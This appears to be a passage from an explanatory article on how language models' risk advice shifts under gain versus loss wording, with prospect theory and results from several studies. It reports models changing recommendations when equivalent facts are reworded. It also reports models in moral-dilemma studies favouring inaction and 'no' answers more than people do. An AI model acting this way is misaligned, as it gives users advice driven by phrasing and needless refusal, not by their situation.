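# Human-like decision patterns in language models that advise on high-stakes decisions

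## What framing effects are and how language models came to advise on risk

A framing effect is a change in choice or advice caused by describing the same facts in different words. For example, a patient asking a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether to have an operation might write that it has a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The first is a gain wording because it names the good outcome, and the second is a loss wording because it names the chance of missing it. People tend to choose differently depending on the wording, even though the odds are the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) that language models are framing-sensitive too, meaning that their advice changes more between equivalent wordings than when the same wording is repeated.

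### From information to automatic decision

Decision support is software that gives a recommendation or a risk estimate to a person or process that then decides. Such software varies in how much of the decision it leaves to people. Some systems only supply information, such as a summary of the published results for an operation, and the patient and surgeon draw their own conclusion. Others recommend a choice, which a person can still refuse. Some produce decisions that take effect automatically, as when an insurer's system turns down a claim and sends the letter. The boundaries between these types are not sharp. A summary that opens with the death rate already steers the reader towards one choice, and a recommendation is close to an automatic decision if a busy reviewer (the person who checks the advice in a single case) approves it within seconds.

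The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected responses from 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026. Of these, 72% said they had brought at least one of 17 named AI uses into their practice, and another 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The headline figure of 81% combines the two groups, though *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the urgent-care journal JUCM, gave it as the share of physicians who use AI in their work. The 2023 figure was 38%, but that year's questionnaire had no option for physicians who were unsure, so 72% is a fairer comparison than 81%.

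Much of this use is for getting information. Among physicians, 39% use AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% use it for assistive diagnosis, which is closer to a recommendation, up from 12%. That share may grow quickly, since 45% of physicians who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice either used it already or expected to by the end of 2026. The questions covered AI in general, so some of these diagnostic tools are probably image readers, not language models.

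Physicians have also tried to limit how much AI decides on its own. At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association opposed letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace physician review in insurers' coverage decisions, JUCM reported. It also wanted physicians to oversee AI used in patient care.

Decision-support tools are much older than language models, but wording had little chance to affect the output of the earlier tools. A hospital risk calculator takes age, blood pressure and test results in fixed boxes, where a user enters a figure such as 60% without describing it in words. A language model takes the question as the user writes it, so the phrasing can affect its advice.

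It gets this ability from two rounds of training. In pretraining, the developer (the company that builds the model) trains it on large amounts of text, typically to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning then turns the result into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The assistant will take questions about surgery, investments, job offers or legal claims as readily as questions about recipes. This is how a general text program ended up advising on risk, though nobody designed it as a risk calculator.

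### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of a framing effect comes from a classroom questionnaire. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students had to pick one of two programs. One group of 152 read this pair:

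- Program A saves 200 people.
- Program B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same cover story with a different pair:

- Under program C, 400 people die.
- Program D has a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die.

Here only 22% took the sure option, and 78% gambled. Yet option C is equivalent to A, since 400 die if 200 of 600 people live, and D is likewise equivalent to B. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so the effect is not limited to students.

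The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For A it is 200 survivors. For B it is 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0, which is also 200, and C and D come to the same number. Someone who cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer any of the four.

A person may reasonably prefer A to B because they dislike gambling with lives. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that ordinary utility theory can accommodate this dislike, but the same person should then prefer C to D. The theory can't accommodate a preference that reverses when only the description changes. Such a reversal violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice.

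Nobody in the disease problem ends up with a worse option, but another of the 1981 problems shows that framing can lead people to choose one. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. Yet 73% of people picked the worse combination and 3% picked the better one. When a different group of 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

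### Prospect theory, and the flip worked through

Kahneman and Tversky explain the effect with prospect theory, their account of risky choice. Unlike expected value theory, it holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final states, and that the weight they give each outcome differs from its probability. The "saved" wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor counts as a gain, while the "die" wording sets it at zero deaths, so every death counts as a loss.

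Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both parts. They recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble for money beside a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount, which pinned down how much the gamble was worth to that student. The value function they fitted is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

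v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss, where x is negative

The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional unit count for a bit less than the one before. The 2.25 is loss aversion: a loss hurts a little over twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weight that a probability p receives is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ equal to 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All of these are medians across the 25 students. For an option with a single outcome other than zero, the total is just the weight times the value.

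Putting the disease problem through these formulas gives the following.

| Option | Expected survivors | Weight × value | Prospect-theory value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 200 saved for certain | 200 | 1 × 105.9 | 105.9 |
| B: 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 200 | 0.3360 × 278.5 | 93.6 |
| C: 400 die for certain | 200 | 1 × −438.5 | −438.5 |
| D: 2/3 chance that 600 die | 200 | 0.5636 × −626.5 | −353.1 |

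The sure option scores higher under the gain wording (105.9 against 93.6), but the gamble scores higher under the loss wording (−353.1 against −438.5). The preferred option changes even though the expected number of survivors is 200 for both options under both wordings.

Loss aversion multiplies the values of C and D by the same 2.25, so it doesn't change which option the formula favors. Without it, the values would be −194.9 and −157.0, and the formula would still favor the gamble. In the gain version, nearly all of the effect comes from the curve of the value function, since a 1/3 chance gets a weight of 0.336, almost exactly its true probability. Probability weighting matters more in the loss version, where a 2/3 chance of disaster gets a weight of only 0.564, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between D and C.

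The weighting function also limits where the pattern applies, because it inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Students in the 1992 study valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at a median of $78, well under its expected value of $95, but they valued a 5% chance at $14, nearly three times its expected value of $5. They considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain. People therefore tend to be cautious about gains and bold about losses when probabilities are moderate or high, but the pattern reverses when they are low, as they are for many medical risks, such as rare side effects.

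These figures illustrate a mechanism but do not measure how people value lives, since the students made choices about dollar amounts in the tens and hundreds. More fundamentally, Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of how people arrive at a frame. Their formulas apply only once someone has settled on a reference point, and do not supply one if a patient's message mixes "saved" and "lost".

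Exact expected values are also rare outside the laboratory. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) includes a scenario in which a wildfire threatens 600 hectares. One option saves 200 hectares for certain, and the other is a gamble whose chance of saving all 600 is somewhere between 10% and 50%. The gamble therefore saves between 60 and 300 hectares on average, so the facts don't make either option correct. A framing test can still detect whether an adviser chooses inconsistently when the wording changes.

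### How large the effect is in people

In the original 1981 result, the share choosing the sure option fell by an unusually large 50 percentage points, from 72% to 22%. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar tasks, Kühberger reports that 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. The gap was about 26 points in a later project that varied the topic, stakes, probabilities and layout, and much the same in a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries. The effect is therefore real and holds across tasks and countries, but at around half its original size. An experiment that uses the 1981 percentages as the human benchmark will overstate the effect to expect from a human-like language model.

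About a quarter of people in each version of the original study also did not show the pattern, and prospect theory does not explain why. Kühberger argues that the theory, taken literally, predicts that everyone will choose the sure option when outcomes are framed as gains and the risky option when they are framed as losses. The data contradict that prediction about as strongly as they contradict the prediction that people are indifferent between the options. He also describes an experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which the framing effect disappeared when the sure option stated both outcomes, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die".

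### Two kinds of framing that can push in opposite directions

By the 1990s the literature on framing looked contradictory, with positive wording making people more cautious in some studies and less so in others. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that researchers were using one name for different things. The disease problem is risky-choice framing: there is a sure option and a gamble, and the wording changes how willing people are to take the risk. In attribute framing there is only one thing to judge, and the wording changes how good it looks. Beef that is 75% lean gets better ratings than beef that is 25% fat, and a 90% survival rate is more reassuring than a 10% mortality rate. (Levin and colleagues also separated out goal framing, where a message stresses either the benefit of doing something or the cost of not doing it. According to Kühberger,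 the effects there are very small and mostly insignificant.)

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery was more attractive to all three groups, including the physicians, when the figures gave the probability of living rather than the probability of dying.

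Surgery is the option that can kill the patient during the operation or soon after. The positive wording therefore moved people towards the treatment with the greater immediate risk, whereas in the disease problem it moved them towards safety. *Numbers do not add up* (Macchi, Zulato and colleagues, 2021) discusses this reversal. The reversal makes sense if the surgery question is treated as attribute framing, because "90% survive" makes surgery look better and people choose what looks better.

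The patient at the start of this section faces a similar choice, a yes-or-no decision about one operation with one probability. If attribute framing applies, the operation should seem more appealing under the 60% (gain) wording than under the 40% (loss) wording. Someone who simply applied the pattern from the disease problem would expect the reverse, with more caution under the gain wording. A claim that an adviser "shows the human framing effect" therefore means little unless we know which kind of question the adviser answered.

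### Are the two wordings really equivalent?

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, raise a serious objection to calling these responses irrational. They accept that "80% survive" and "20% die" are logically equivalent, but note that the speaker's choice between them also gives the listener information, because speakers don't choose at random. Suppose a surgeon mentions survival 80% of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one and 40% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise mentions mortality. A patient who initially thinks the treatment is equally likely to be better or not should, by Bayes' rule, raise the probability that it is better to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, if the surgeon mentions survival, and lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or one quarter, if the surgeon mentions mortality.

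Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence for such leaked information in attribute framing and consider the case for it in risky choices less clear. The objection is strongest when the speaker knows something the listener does not. It is much weaker when patients describe their own situation and have only the numbers to go on, because their phrasing then reflects their mood, or the leaflet they copied from, more than it reflects the operation.

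### Anchoring and omission bias

Anchoring, another human pattern, is easy to confuse with framing. It is the tendency to be pulled towards a number or opinion met early on. A doctor who reads "probable pneumonia" at the top of a referral letter tends to lean more towards pneumonia than one who sees the same findings without the guess. Unlike framing, which only rewords a question, anchoring adds a number or opinion to it.

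Omission bias is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. A parent with this bias minds a death from a vaccine more than a death from the disease the vaccine prevents. In a yes-or-no question about an operation, omission bias and a loss wording both make "no" more likely, so telling them apart requires asking the question in both wordings. An adviser that says "no" to both the 60% version and the 40% version may have an omission bias, or may just be careful, but it has not shown a framing effect.

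## How much a model's advice changes when the same risk is reworded

Zhang and colleagues asked language models the same questions in two different wordings and compared the answers. They used 240 situations in which someone is considering a serious step, with 60 each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted the situations, the researchers selected and edited them, and two annotators checked that both wordings of each situation described the same decision.

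In one of the 240 situations, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain wording includes a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording includes a 40% chance that there won't be one. Both end with "What should I do?" Each situation also has a neutral wording and four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), which makes 240 × 3 × 4 = 2,880 prompts.

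Seven models answered each prompt in a new conversation. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rate the step's risk and their confidence in the recommendation from 1 to 5.

### A third of the recommendations change, but few flip

Zhang and colleagues grouped each model's answers to all three wordings of the same situation at the same probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of the 6,644 complete groups (32.4%), but it flipped between yes and no in only 42 (0.63%).

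In all the other changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". In 1,301 groups the model was uncertain under the gain wording and answered no under the loss wording. In another 681 it answered yes under the gain wording and was uncertain under the loss wording. These two patterns make up 92% of all the changes, and in both the loss wording makes the model less willing to recommend the step.

The 32.4% figure is a better guide than the 0.63% figure to how often wording affects what happens next, although it is not the rate of opposite advice. A change from "no" to "uncertain" can lead the person asking to get a second opinion instead of dropping the idea. Software that sends uncertain cases to a reviewer and closes the rest would also treat the two answers differently.

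The loss wording also produced firmer answers. The models' confidence ratings rose by an average of 0.35 points. Three people then rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced which. They rated the answers to the loss wording as guiding the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23 on a 5-point scale) and making the step look riskier (3.51 against 3.24). The raters agreed with each other only moderately, so these small differences are rough. They still fit the recommendations, since a worried patient who writes about the 40% chance of failure tends to be advised more clearly against the operation.

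The models differ a lot:

| Model | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

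GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average; the other six models average about 27%. Stronger models are not always more consistent, since GPT-5 changed its recommendation more often than GPT-4.1-mini. The ranking also depends on whether consistency is measured by recommendations or by risk ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in a third of groups while its risk rating barely moved. GPT-4.1-mini changed its recommendation less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its risk rating moved more.

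Wording mattered most when success was unlikely. The loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, by 0.29 at 40%, by 0.21 at 60% and by 0.11 at 80%. It also raised confidence by 0.79 points at a 20% chance of success, but slightly lowered it at 80%. Models may answer "uncertain" to "a 20% chance of success" because it suggests some hope, and a confident "no" to "an 80% chance of not succeeding" because it reads as a warning, though this is a guess from the averages. If it's right, people asking about experimental treatments or weak legal claims are the most exposed to this effect.

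### Rewording compared with simply asking again

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the 32.4% could be noise. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the situations in a more conversational style and gave each version to three of the models three times. Two answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings, so noise can explain only a small part of the effect. The conversational style made little difference, with 34.2% of recommendations changing, compared with 36.8% under the original templates.

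The average effect holds up across styles of prompt, but the results for individual models are less stable. On the conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, and GPT-4o-mini in 56.5%. In the full test, Gemini had changed more often than Claude, so a buyer who used one set of prompts to pick the steadier of these two might well pick the wrong one. The repeat rate of 7.1% is an average over the three models, which makes it hard to tell how far Gemini's 14.1% exceeds its own noise.

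### Choosing between a sure thing and a gamble

The startup question has one action to accept or reject. Chandramouli and Gernand instead tested choices between a sure option and a gamble, as in the disease problem. Besides the wildfire, their scenarios involve an outbreak, a reserve fund and a storm. Each scenario puts 600 units at risk (600 people, $600,000 and so on). The sure option saves a third of them, and the gamble saves either all or none.

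Six models received every scenario in both wordings, with the two options in random order. They had to reply with a single letter, so they could not answer "uncertain". With 30 runs per condition and paraphrases of the original scenarios, the experiment produced 11,519 choices.

Given only the scenario, all six models chose the safe option far less often under the loss wording than under the gain wording. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option in 84% of runs under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording. Even the smallest drop is larger than the 22 points that Kühberger's meta-analysis found in people, though the tasks are not identical.

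These prompts are very short, and a real adviser would usually have more to read, so Chandramouli and Gernand let the models open information cards before choosing. Each scenario had seven cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and each card had one line about the safe option and one about the gamble. The model saw the titles, named the two, three or four cards it wanted, read them and then chose. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often the models chose the safe option under gain wording and under loss wording.

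| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Of the 18 gaps measured after a model read cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was larger after four cards than after none. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to count a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met that standard.

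Chandramouli and Gernand also give two reasons to doubt that the cards themselves caused the whole improvement. The first is that adding cards changed the prompt format. The model answered in a single step without cards, but with cards it first chose what to read and then answered, so the drop from no cards to two mixes the effects of the information and the format. The second is that results were mixed from two cards to four, where the format stayed the same. The gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

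The other reason is that the cards favor the safe option. They mostly describe delays, side effects and wider damage from the gamble, and the models usually opened the "Worst case" and "Reliability" cards, which restate its downside. Under the gain wording, the models already took the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs, so the cards could raise that rate only slightly. Under the loss wording, GPT-4.1 went from choosing the safe option in 38% of runs to 96%. The gap between the two wordings can close this way even if the model is as sensitive to wording as before, because it has good reasons to play safe in both versions. Testing cards that favor the gamble would be a useful check.

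A third possibility is that the cards worked because together they contain both wordings. The "Benefits" card shows how much each option saves, and the "Worst case" card shows how much it loses. A model that opened both saw the savings and the losses, whichever wording it started from. This is close to one of the remedies that Zhang and colleagues tried.

The remaining gaps in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came almost entirely from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 took the safe option there in 66 of 90 runs (73.3%) and GPT-4o in 59 of 90 (65.6%), compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps were 3 points or less. The famous disease problem may have appeared in their training text, or the mention of deaths may itself affect their choices. Either way, a test that used only the disease problem would have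 overstated how much wording affects these two models. The gap without cards also varied between the original scenarios and their paraphrases, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. Students who had opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 points less often in the loss-worded scenarios, but there was no clear difference when they had opened more. This can't show that reading protects people from framing, because the students saw each topic in only one wording, always saw the gain-worded scenarios first, and decided for themselves how much to read.

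### Reasoning models and lotteries

All six models in the card study answered directly. A reasoning model works through a problem first, and its working might show that 200 saved out of 600 is the same as 400 lost. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models, some conversational and some reasoning, and gave the same choices to 360 people. The questions came from three pairs of simple lotteries, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The researchers also varied the order of the options, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether the question gave the odds or a list of past payoffs. They put each of the resulting 324 questions to every model ten times.

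Ge and colleagues report that framing a choice as a gain or a loss strongly affected the conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5) but hardly affected the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). The reasoning models chose much like a calculator that always takes the higher expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models.

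To find out what separates the groups, Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in two versions. Qwen2.5-7B has a general version and one trained for mathematics, while Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each have a conversational version and a reasoning version. They fitted a form of prospect theory to each model's choices, with a "decisiveness" parameter that runs from 0.01 (practically a coin flip) to 1,000 (always taking the option with the higher value). For losses with stated odds, decisiveness was 0.01 in the general Qwen2.5 and 403 in the mathematical one. It rose from 0.01 in the conversational Qwen3 to 1,000 in the reasoning version, and from 121 to 1,000 in the corresponding versions of Olmo.

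Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. The pairs also suggest this, but later fine-tuning can apparently undo some of what reasoning training achieves. In the Olmo pair, the developers built the conversational version from an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate stage) of the reasoning version, and that checkpoint was far more decisive about losses than the finished conversational model.

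### What frame consistency measures

The claim about framing rests on a score called frame consistency:

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option, such as the gamble, when the lottery is about gains or losses. A score of 1 means perfect consistency.

The difficulty is that Ge and colleagues' loss frame changes the lottery itself, whereas option C in the disease problem was option A in other words. In their loss version, the model must choose between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500, instead of choosing between gains of those amounts. Someone who goes by expected payoff should take the gamble in the gain version (an expected gain of 4,000 beats a certain 3,500) and refuse it in the loss version (an expected loss of 4,000 is worse than a certain loss of 3,500). The formula accounts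 for this by counting a switch between the two versions as consistent.

Applying the formula to some imaginary choosers shows what follows.

| Chooser | Takes the gamble when winning | Takes the gamble when losing | Frame consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes by expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory strictly | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

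A person who follows the textbook human pattern of playing safe with gains and gambling with losses gets a perfect score, and so does someone who answers by flipping a coin. This probably helps explain why Ge and colleagues were surprised to find that people were much less sensitive to framing than conversational models. A model that habitually answers "A" would score 0. Conversational models were also strongly affected by the order of the options, so part of their low score may come from that order rather than from gains and losses.

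The split between the two groups of models is real, since the correlations with expected payoff don't depend on this score. The study shows that reasoning models calculate simple lotteries correctly, for losses as well as gains, but not that their answers stay the same when the same facts are reworded. Chandramouli and Gernand left reasoning models out partly because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing, so none of the three studies gave a reasoning model a choice like the disease problem in both wordings. Calculation wouldn't settle that choice anyway, because its options all have the same expected value.

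### Why a model can look stable in one study and unstable in another

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the stable reasoning models in the lottery study, but it changed its recommendation in 32.6% of the matched groups in Zhang and colleagues' test. GPT-5 did so in 33.4%, while the closely related GPT-5.1 was stable in the lottery study. The lottery study did not reword anything, which explains much of the conflict. Two other differences between the tasks also matter for predicting when a reasoning model's advice will hold steady.

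The lotteries state everything needed to work out the better option, but the startup question gives a 60% chance of "a positive financial outcome" without any amounts. A model therefore has to assume how much the person might gain and whether failure means losing all $8,000, and the wording could well influence those assumptions.

Ge and colleagues' own data support this explanation. When they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which makes the calculation harder, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved noticeably away from choosing by expected payoff. Nearly all the open reasoning models moved much more sharply, though GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little.

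GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did shift in a test without clear payoffs. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asked seven models to respond to short descriptions of management decisions on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Changing the frame moved the average answer by about a third of the scale, and every model moved in the opposite direction to the one expected from people. Across the six biases tested, reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models answering without reasoning. The test had only five framing questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models are generally immune to framing.

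Reasoning models seem much steadier when a rule decides the case. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories did not change the decisions of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini in any of nine such scenarios. This supports the point only indirectly, because an emotional story does not reword a risk as a gain or a loss.

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a voting game in which anyone who picks A survives, while those who pick B survive only if enough others also pick B. One version stressed the reader's own survival, and the other stressed that everyone would survive if most people picked B. The share picking B was 4.3% in the first version and 68.8% in the second. In an exploratory comparison, the difference was about 25 points for answers with visible reasoning and 76 points for the rest. Reasoning seems to reduce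 the effect without removing it, although different models contributed to the two groups. The two versions also did not contrast gains with losses.

The other difference is that Zhang and colleagues offered "uncertain" as an answer. If only flips between yes and no counted, GPT-5 would have changed its answer in 1.5% of groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2%, and both would look nearly as stable as they did in the lotteries. Some of the apparent instability therefore depends on the models having a middle answer to choose.

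A model that rarely changes its answer when it can say "uncertain" can still be swayed by wording when it has to choose. GPT-4o-mini is the only model in both Zhang and colleagues' test and the card study. With "uncertain" available, it flipped between yes and no in just 2% of groups. When it had to choose between a safe option and a gamble, the gap between the wordings was 60 points, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

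Of the two differences, the missing payoffs seem to better explain why reasoning models shift at all, while the option to answer "uncertain" mostly affects how they shift. None of these studies tested this directly by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the startup question with and without the amounts at stake, and with and without the "uncertain" option. Until someone does, good performance on lotteries is weak evidence that a model will give steady advice about an operation or a lawsuit, where the payoffs are rarely stated.

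### Loss wording can make advice more cautious or more risky

Loss wording made the models more cautious in Zhang and colleagues' test but led them to gamble in the card study. GPT-4o-mini showed both effects. People show the same reversal between attribute framing and risky-choice framing.

The effect on a patient depends on how the question is set up. A patient who asks whether to have an operation with a 40% chance of failure is more likely to be advised against it. If a patient instead asks the model to choose between a treatment that will certainly cause some loss of function in a hand and one that could save all or none of it, the wording may push the advice towards the riskier treatment. A developer can't fix both problems by making the model a bit bolder or a bit more careful whenever a question mentions a loss.

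### Tests on the newest models

The models in these studies are less capable than the best ones available in December 2026. A short search that month found no published gain-loss test of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. It is unknown whether those models' advice changes less when a risk is reworded, and the older results offer little basis for a guess.

The most recent system with a published test is Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested it between September 30 and October 5, 2026, on a classic choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, worded in terms of either gains or losses. The wording barely changed Jev's choices, with the certain option taken in 100% of runs under the gain wording and 97% under the loss wording.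 But the probability it assigned to the gamble was 34 points higher under the loss wording. In an adapted version of the problem, Jev always chose the certain option, and the probability it assigned to the gamble was 11 points lower under the loss wording.

Such hidden shifts matter when other software uses the probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model assigns that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer is the same.

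## How closely the patterns resemble human ones, and where in training they arise

Calling a model's bias "human-like" can mean that rewording a question shifts the model's answer in the same direction as a person's, by about the same amount, or for the same reason. A hospital that knows only the direction can guess whether the phrase "a 40% chance of failure" will make the model more or less likely to recommend a treatment, but not whether the model is less affected by wording than the doctors it assists. Remedies that work on people may do nothing for a model whose bias has a different cause.

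### Often the same direction, with exceptions

Models reproduce the direction of human effects fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a large replication by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

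Results on framing are also mixed. Describing outcomes as losses made all six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's test take more risks, as it does with people, but it made every model in Kraishan's management scenarios take fewer.

The broadest survey, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models for eight biases. The researchers wrote 220 template scenarios with psychologists, filled in each one 25 ways and posed every version at five levels of detail. Across more than 2.8 million answers, the models gave the answer that a bias predicts in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. Larger models tended to be less biased. More detail in the prompt reduced most biases, but it increased the tendency to attribute people's behavior to their character.

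That range is hard to interpret as a measure of human likeness. One framing question gives a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because 11% mortality means 89% success. But a model that picked at random would choose the second surgeon half the time. Some "biased" answers are also defensible, such as taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average. Knipper and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so the survey shows that models differ widely but not whether they do better or worse than people do.

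### Moral dilemmas: the same reluctance to act, only stronger

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household should save water in a drought.

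In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing. This omission bias is well known in people, but the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

In the other nine dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people, but this too depended on whether altruism required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a useful job one hates. A pure preference for inaction would have produced figures near 0% and 100%, so the models seem to have leaned towards both altruism and inaction.

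The second study, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people did not share. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

These two biases can lead a model to give a patient very different advice. Suppose the patient asks "Should I have the operation?" and, in another conversation, "Should I go without the operation?" A model with only an omission bias answers no and then yes, consistently advising against surgery. A model that just leans towards "no" gives that answer both times, so its advice depends on how the patient asked.

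In the third study, Cheung and colleagues gave 491 people everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Both biases appeared again in the models. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, roughly two to seven times as large.

### How much comes from the word "no"

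Thirteen moral dilemmas are a small basis for a claim about models in general, so Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the model decides whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model decides whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" to both does nothing each time, even though the deer lives on in pain in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias.

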